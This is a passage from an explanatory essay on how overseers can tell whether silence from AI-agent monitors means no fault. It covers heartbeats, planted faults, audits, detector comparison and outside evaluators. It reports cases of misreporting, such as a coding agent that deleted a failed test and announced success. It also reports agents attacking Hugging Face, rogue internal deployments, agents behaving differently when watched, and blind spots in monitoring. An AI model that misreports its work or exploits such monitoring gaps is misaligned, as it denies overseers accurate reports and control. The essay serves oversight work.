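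AI companies have had gaps in their monitoring that such a list might have exposed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. The monitoring covered only agents that ran in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and missed all calls to subagents, which an agent launches to handle part of its work. At OpenAI, the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

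Writing the signs down first also makes it harder to reinterpret them later. NASA's managers would have found it harder to accept the damage to the shuttle's booster O-rings if they had agreed in writing before the flights that any erosion was a failure. The team should also estimate in advance how likely each warning is if the failure occurs, because after a month without warnings they will know which estimates would make the system look safe.

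The list covers only failures that somebody thought of, and few people would have included 1,200 agents setting up their own message board. Checking against such a list can therefore reveal low recall but can't confirm high recall.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a message that a channel sends at regular intervals to show that it is working. GitLab's important jobs send one on every run. Because a broken channel stops sending heartbeats, people can tell it apart from one that has no warnings to report.

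A monitor might catch 95% of faults and wrongly flag 5% of sound cases while it runs, but have a 10% chance of having stopped unnoticed. It would then catch 85.5% of faults overall, and its silence would lower a 10% chance of a fault to 1.7%. If a heartbeat signal confirmed that the monitor was running, the same silence would lower the chance from 10% to 0.6%.

A program should watch for missing heartbeats, because a person who gets a routine email every morning may not notice the morning it doesn't arrive. The program should run on separate equipment from the monitor, or one failure could stop both. It also has to allow for lost messages. If a monitor sends a heartbeat every hour and the network loses 1% of them, the program will raise about seven false alarms a month. Waiting for two missing heartbeats in a row cuts this to about one a year if the losses are independent, but a failed monitor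 can then go unnoticed for an extra hour.

A heartbeat shows only that the parts that produce and carry it are working. A heartbeat sent by any other route could have kept arriving while the mail server rejected GitLab's backup warnings. To test delivery, a heartbeat has to follow the same route as a real warning, for example as a weekly test email that the engineer on duty must acknowledge.

The 67 empty checks in Wu's assistant could have sent every heartbeat on time for months. A heartbeat is more useful if it includes how much work the channel has done, such as the number of runs a monitor has read since its last message. If agents made 41,000 runs and the monitor read 35,000, its coverage was 85%, but even full coverage doesn't guarantee that a monitor will recognise a fault.

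### Planting known faults

An overseer can find out whether a check detects faults by giving it a known fault. Scientists use the term "positive control" for a sample known to contain what a test should detect. If the control produces no warning, either the check missed the fault or the warning did not reach the overseer.

Programmers use positive controls in mutation testing, which *LittleDarwin* (2017) explains in its description of a tool for the purpose. The tool starts with a program that passes all its tests, makes a small change, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and runs the tests again. The altered program is called a mutant. If a test fails, the suite has "killed" the mutant, and if every test still passes, the mutant has survived. After many such changes, the tool calculates a score:

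mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test could kill it. No method can identify every equivalent mutant, so people must judge some of the survivors themselves. If a suite kills 150 of 200 mutants and 20 of the survivors are equivalent, excluding those 20 raises its score from 75% to 83%.

*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) studied almost 15 million mutants that Google had generated over six years. Google runs 500 million tests a day, so it can't try every possible mutant. Its system alters only lines that a programmer has just changed and that at least one test runs, and it makes one mutant per line. It then shows the programmer and the reviewers some of the mutants that the tests didn't catch, before they accept the change.

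Petrović and colleagues found that developers wrote more tests for a file the more often they had seen mutants in it. They found no such increase where developers saw only which lines their tests had run. The study was not a randomised experiment, but the researchers examined and rejected three other explanations. They also analysed serious bugs that Google had already fixed. The results suggest that, when a programmer introduced the bug, mutation testing would have reported a mutant that the existing tests missed, and that the tests written for the eventual fix would have detected that mutant.

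Google's system makes mutants only in lines that at least one test runs, so its score would overestimate recall over the whole program. If a test suite runs 70% of the lines and kills 90% of the mutants in them, it would catch about 63% of similar faults spread evenly over all the lines.

According to *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021), mutation testing relies on two hypotheses to justify using small changes in place of real faults. One is that competent programmers write code that is close to correct, so their mistakes are small. The other, known as the coupling effect, is that tests able to catch simple faults will also catch most of the complex ones. Neither hypothesis helps with missing code, because mutation testing only alters code that exists. It therefore can't expose the most common flaw in the study by Bai and colleagues, which was a defence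 that the agent had left out.

Airports use positive controls to test baggage screeners. An X-ray machine can add an image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag and record whether the screener notices it. The fake images also mean that screeners see apparent threats more often, which may help them notice real ones.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are artificial records of an agent doing something harmful. The result depends on where the tester inserts the records. The monitor in the earlier example flags 80% of the faulty runs it reads but has an effective recall of 61%. A tester will measure 80% by giving the records directly to that monitor, but 61% by running the activity through the live system and counting only the cases that a reviewer recognises. The 61% is the figure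 to use in the formula for silence.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, therefore wants companies to publish the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share of those that the reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its system, and that it sometimes updates its filters without measuring the effect on recall. A detection rate measured before such an update may no longer be accurate.

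### How many planted faults are enough

If a check has recall r, and its results on different planted faults are independent, it catches all n of them with probability r^n. By the convention behind the rule of three, a perfect score rules out any r for which r^n is below 0.05. The lowest recall that remains plausible is

r = 0.05^(1/n)

If 20 out of 20 faults are caught, the overseer can be 95% confident only that recall exceeds 86%. The last column of the table below shows the chance of a fault when no warning appears, if recall is at this lower limit, the prior chance of a fault is 10% and the false alarm rate is 5%.

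| Planted faults, all caught | Recall exceeds (95% confidence) | Chance of a fault after silence, at that recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 86% | 1.6% |
| 60 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 99% | 0.1% |

With the same prior and false alarm rate, an overseer with a loss ratio of 100 needs a recall of about 91%. Catching 34 faults in a row is enough to show this, but catching 20 is not. If the check misses one of 20, the lower limit on its recall drops to 78%. Twenty versions of the same fault are much weaker evidence than 20 different faults, just as similar prompts are weaker evidence than varied ones in a red-team test.

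The main weakness of this method is that planted faults may be easier to catch than real ones. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) uses programs from a standard repository that come with planted faults. Tests caught these faults 60% of the time on average, and the researchers considered the faults too trivial and replaced them with mutants.

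Planted faults can also be too hard to detect. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) describes earlier work in which carefully selected mutants were a good guide to how well tests catch real faults, while hand-planted faults could make the tests look worse than they were. For AI monitors, AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on the test cases. An overseer with only one such figure should therefore treat it as the miss rate for that set of cases, and needs a separate reason to think that real faults resemble them.

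### Auditing runs that nobody flagged

An audit avoids this problem because it looks for real faults. The overseer picks unflagged runs at random and has people examine each one closely. If a monitor has caught 500 real faults and left a million runs unflagged, and auditors find two faults in a random 1,000 of those runs, the estimates are

missed faults = (2 / 1,000) × 1,000,000 = 2,000

recall = 500 / (500 + 2,000) = 20%

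The audit found only two missed faults, so the estimate is imprecise. The 95% range for the total number missed runs from about 240 to about 7,200, which puts recall anywhere between 6% and 67%. Even so, the audit is strong evidence against high recall. If recall were 90%, the monitor would have missed about 56 faults, and fewer than one in 600 audits would find two or more of them in a sample of 1,000.

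Even if the auditors found no faults in their 1,000 runs, the rule of three would allow for up to 3,000 missed faults, so recall could be as low as 14%. To show that recall exceeds 90%, they would have to examine about 54,000 unflagged runs without finding a fault, which would take 9,000 hours at ten minutes a run.

Auditors will find more faults if they concentrate on runs whose suspicion scores fell just below the threshold. Suppose 10,000 of the million runs are in this group, and the auditors find 25 faults in a random 500 of them. This implies about 500 missed faults, and the 25 examples can help improve the monitor. But if the auditors examine another 500 runs from the remaining 990,000 and find no faults, those 990,000 could still contain up to about 5,900. Runs that scored well below the threshold account for most of the uncertainty, and only a large sample of them will reduce it.

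The auditors' mistakes also affect the estimate. If they recognise only half of the faults in the runs they read, the monitor has missed about 4,000 faults, and its recall is 11%. Each sound run they wrongly call faulty adds a thousand to the estimate of missed faults, so a second person should confirm each fault they find.

Auditors also need a complete record. Charnock and colleagues report that, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research estimated that the transcripts were missing around 10% of the agents' activity because the agents' software environments had reset or their runs had ended early. Even reading every transcript would not have shown auditors what happened in those gaps.

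### Comparing two detectors

When two detectors have examined the same runs, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose a monitor finds 60 faults in a set of runs, human reviewers find 40, and 24 faults are on both lists. The monitor has found 24 of the reviewers' 40, or 60%. If it finds the same share of all faults, its 60 finds are 60% of the total:

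total faults = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different faults, so both detectors missed about 24 faults. The calculation requires only two lists of confirmed faults and a way to match them, not planted faults or an audit.

It does need the detectors to miss faults independently. If N is the true number of faults, the estimate will on average be close to

N × P(A) × P(B) / P(A and B)

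where P(A) and P(B) are the two recalls and P(A and B) is the chance that both detectors find the same fault. With independent detectors, P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B), and the estimate is N. If both detectors find the same faults easy, P(A and B) is larger and the estimate is too low. In the example, there might really be 200 faults, half of them of a kind that neither detector can recognise. The lists would be exactly the same, and so would the estimate of 100, but 124 faults would have gone unseen and the monitor's recall would be 30%.

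Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands can test the method because the true total is known to be 1,053. The classifier caught 937, the human testers caught 143, and 137 were caught by both. The formula estimates the total as 937 × 143 / 137, or about 978, which would mean that both missed 35. They actually both missed 110, more than three times as many, because commands missed by one were more likely to be missed by the other.

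Two monitors that run on similar language models may overlap even more. Detectors that specialise in different faults cause the opposite error. Their lists have little in common, so the estimated total is too high.

OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it said that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported, as well as other cases. Because the monitor's list included every fault on the employees' list, the formula's estimate of the total equals the monitor's own count, which implies that the monitor missed nothing. GovAI objects that outsiders learn little from this if employees catch only obvious cases.

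The comparison can be very misleading. Suppose there were 50 obvious faults and 150 subtle ones. The monitor flags all the obvious faults and 30 of the subtle ones, and employees report ten of the obvious ones. The formula gives a total of 80 × 10 / 10 = 80 faults and a recall of 100%, but the monitor flagged only 80 of the 200 faults, so its true recall is 40%. The result is also weak when there are few employee reports. If employees reported five faults and the monitor had flagged all five, that would show only that recall exceeds 55%, and only for faults like those five.

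Comparing detectors is more informative when they use different evidence. A monitor that reads transcripts and a security system that checks network traffic are less likely to miss the same faults. Whatever the estimate, each fault that only one of them caught is an example of what the other misses.

### Inspecting the actual state

Someone still has to decide which flags and findings are real faults, and the surest way is often to look at what the agent has changed. For example, an engineer can check a backup by restoring it, and an accountant can check a refund by looking for the payment.

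In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent asked to update a project's tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion. Anyone who compared the list of tests before and after would have noticed the missing one without reading the reasoning or the announcement.

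An inspection can fail if it uses the same tools as the system it inspects. When the operating system blocked the backups of Wu's assistant, it also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, and their empty output looked normal. The inspector must also know what the right state is. If nobody can look it up, checking invariants, such as counts that must add up, can expose some errors. Inspection is sometimes easy. In Advani's telecom tasks, for example, the customer could check the result. But some faults leave the inspected state unchanged, as when an agent copies confidential files to an outside server without altering the originals.

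Inspection can also reveal a system that behaves differently while it is being watched, provided the system can't tell which ordinary work people will inspect. The overseer compares the fault rate in the inspected work with the rate in an equal number of similar tests. Suppose inspectors find four faults in ordinary work and none in the tests. If the true rates were equal, each fault would be equally likely to appear in either group, and all four would fall in ordinary work one time in 16. With five faults, the chance is one in 32, or about 3%. A few faults can therefore raise serious suspicion, although differences between the ordinary tasks and the tests could also explain the gap.

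### Letting outsiders test the claims

A developer that tests its own monitoring can choose faults that are easy to detect and publish only the favourable results. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, calls for outside evaluators to work within AI companies and try to verify or falsify the companies' safety claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies this approach to monitors and proposes specific claims to test.

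The coverage claim is that the company monitors every setting in which it uses AI internally. One unmonitored setting would refute it, and METR's test at Anthropic found several. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators run agent traffic through the live system to see whether it gets monitored, and examine the rules that assign some traffic to weaker monitors. A developer's own coverage figure may omit a whole class of agents that nobody thought to count.

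The claim about detection is that monitors would notice a "rogue internal deployment", in which an AI system operates inside the company but outside its control. This claim fits the formula for silence well because it is about recall, the chance that monitors would notice a fault if there were one. As worded, it implies 100% recall, which no number of successful tests can establish. A developer could instead claim recall above 95% for a stated kind of fault. Catching all of 59 independent planted faults would support that claim at 95% confidence. The evaluators would need to choose the faults themselves, and planted faults might still not closely resemble real ones.

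Outside testing is slow and expensive. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but stayed for six, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. Companies also keep changing their monitoring, so results go out of date. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter.

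In November 2026, Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. This helps readers interpret a favourable report, since they can see what the evaluators could not examine.

### Matching the method to the cause

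An overseer who suspects a particular reason for a silence can start with the method most likely to expose it.

| Why there was no warning | Method | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no fault | Inspect the actual state | The state is correct |
| Nothing checked for one | Write down where each failure would show; use a heartbeat that counts the runs read | A failure has no channel, or the monitor read fewer runs than took place |
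| The check missed it | Plant faults, audit unflagged runs, compare two detectors | The check passes a known fault, or another search finds faults it missed |
| The warning did not get through | Follow a planted fault all the way to the reader | The log contains a flag, but the reader got no message |
| The system behaved differently while being watched | Inspect ordinary work without notice | Faults are more common in ordinary work than in tests |
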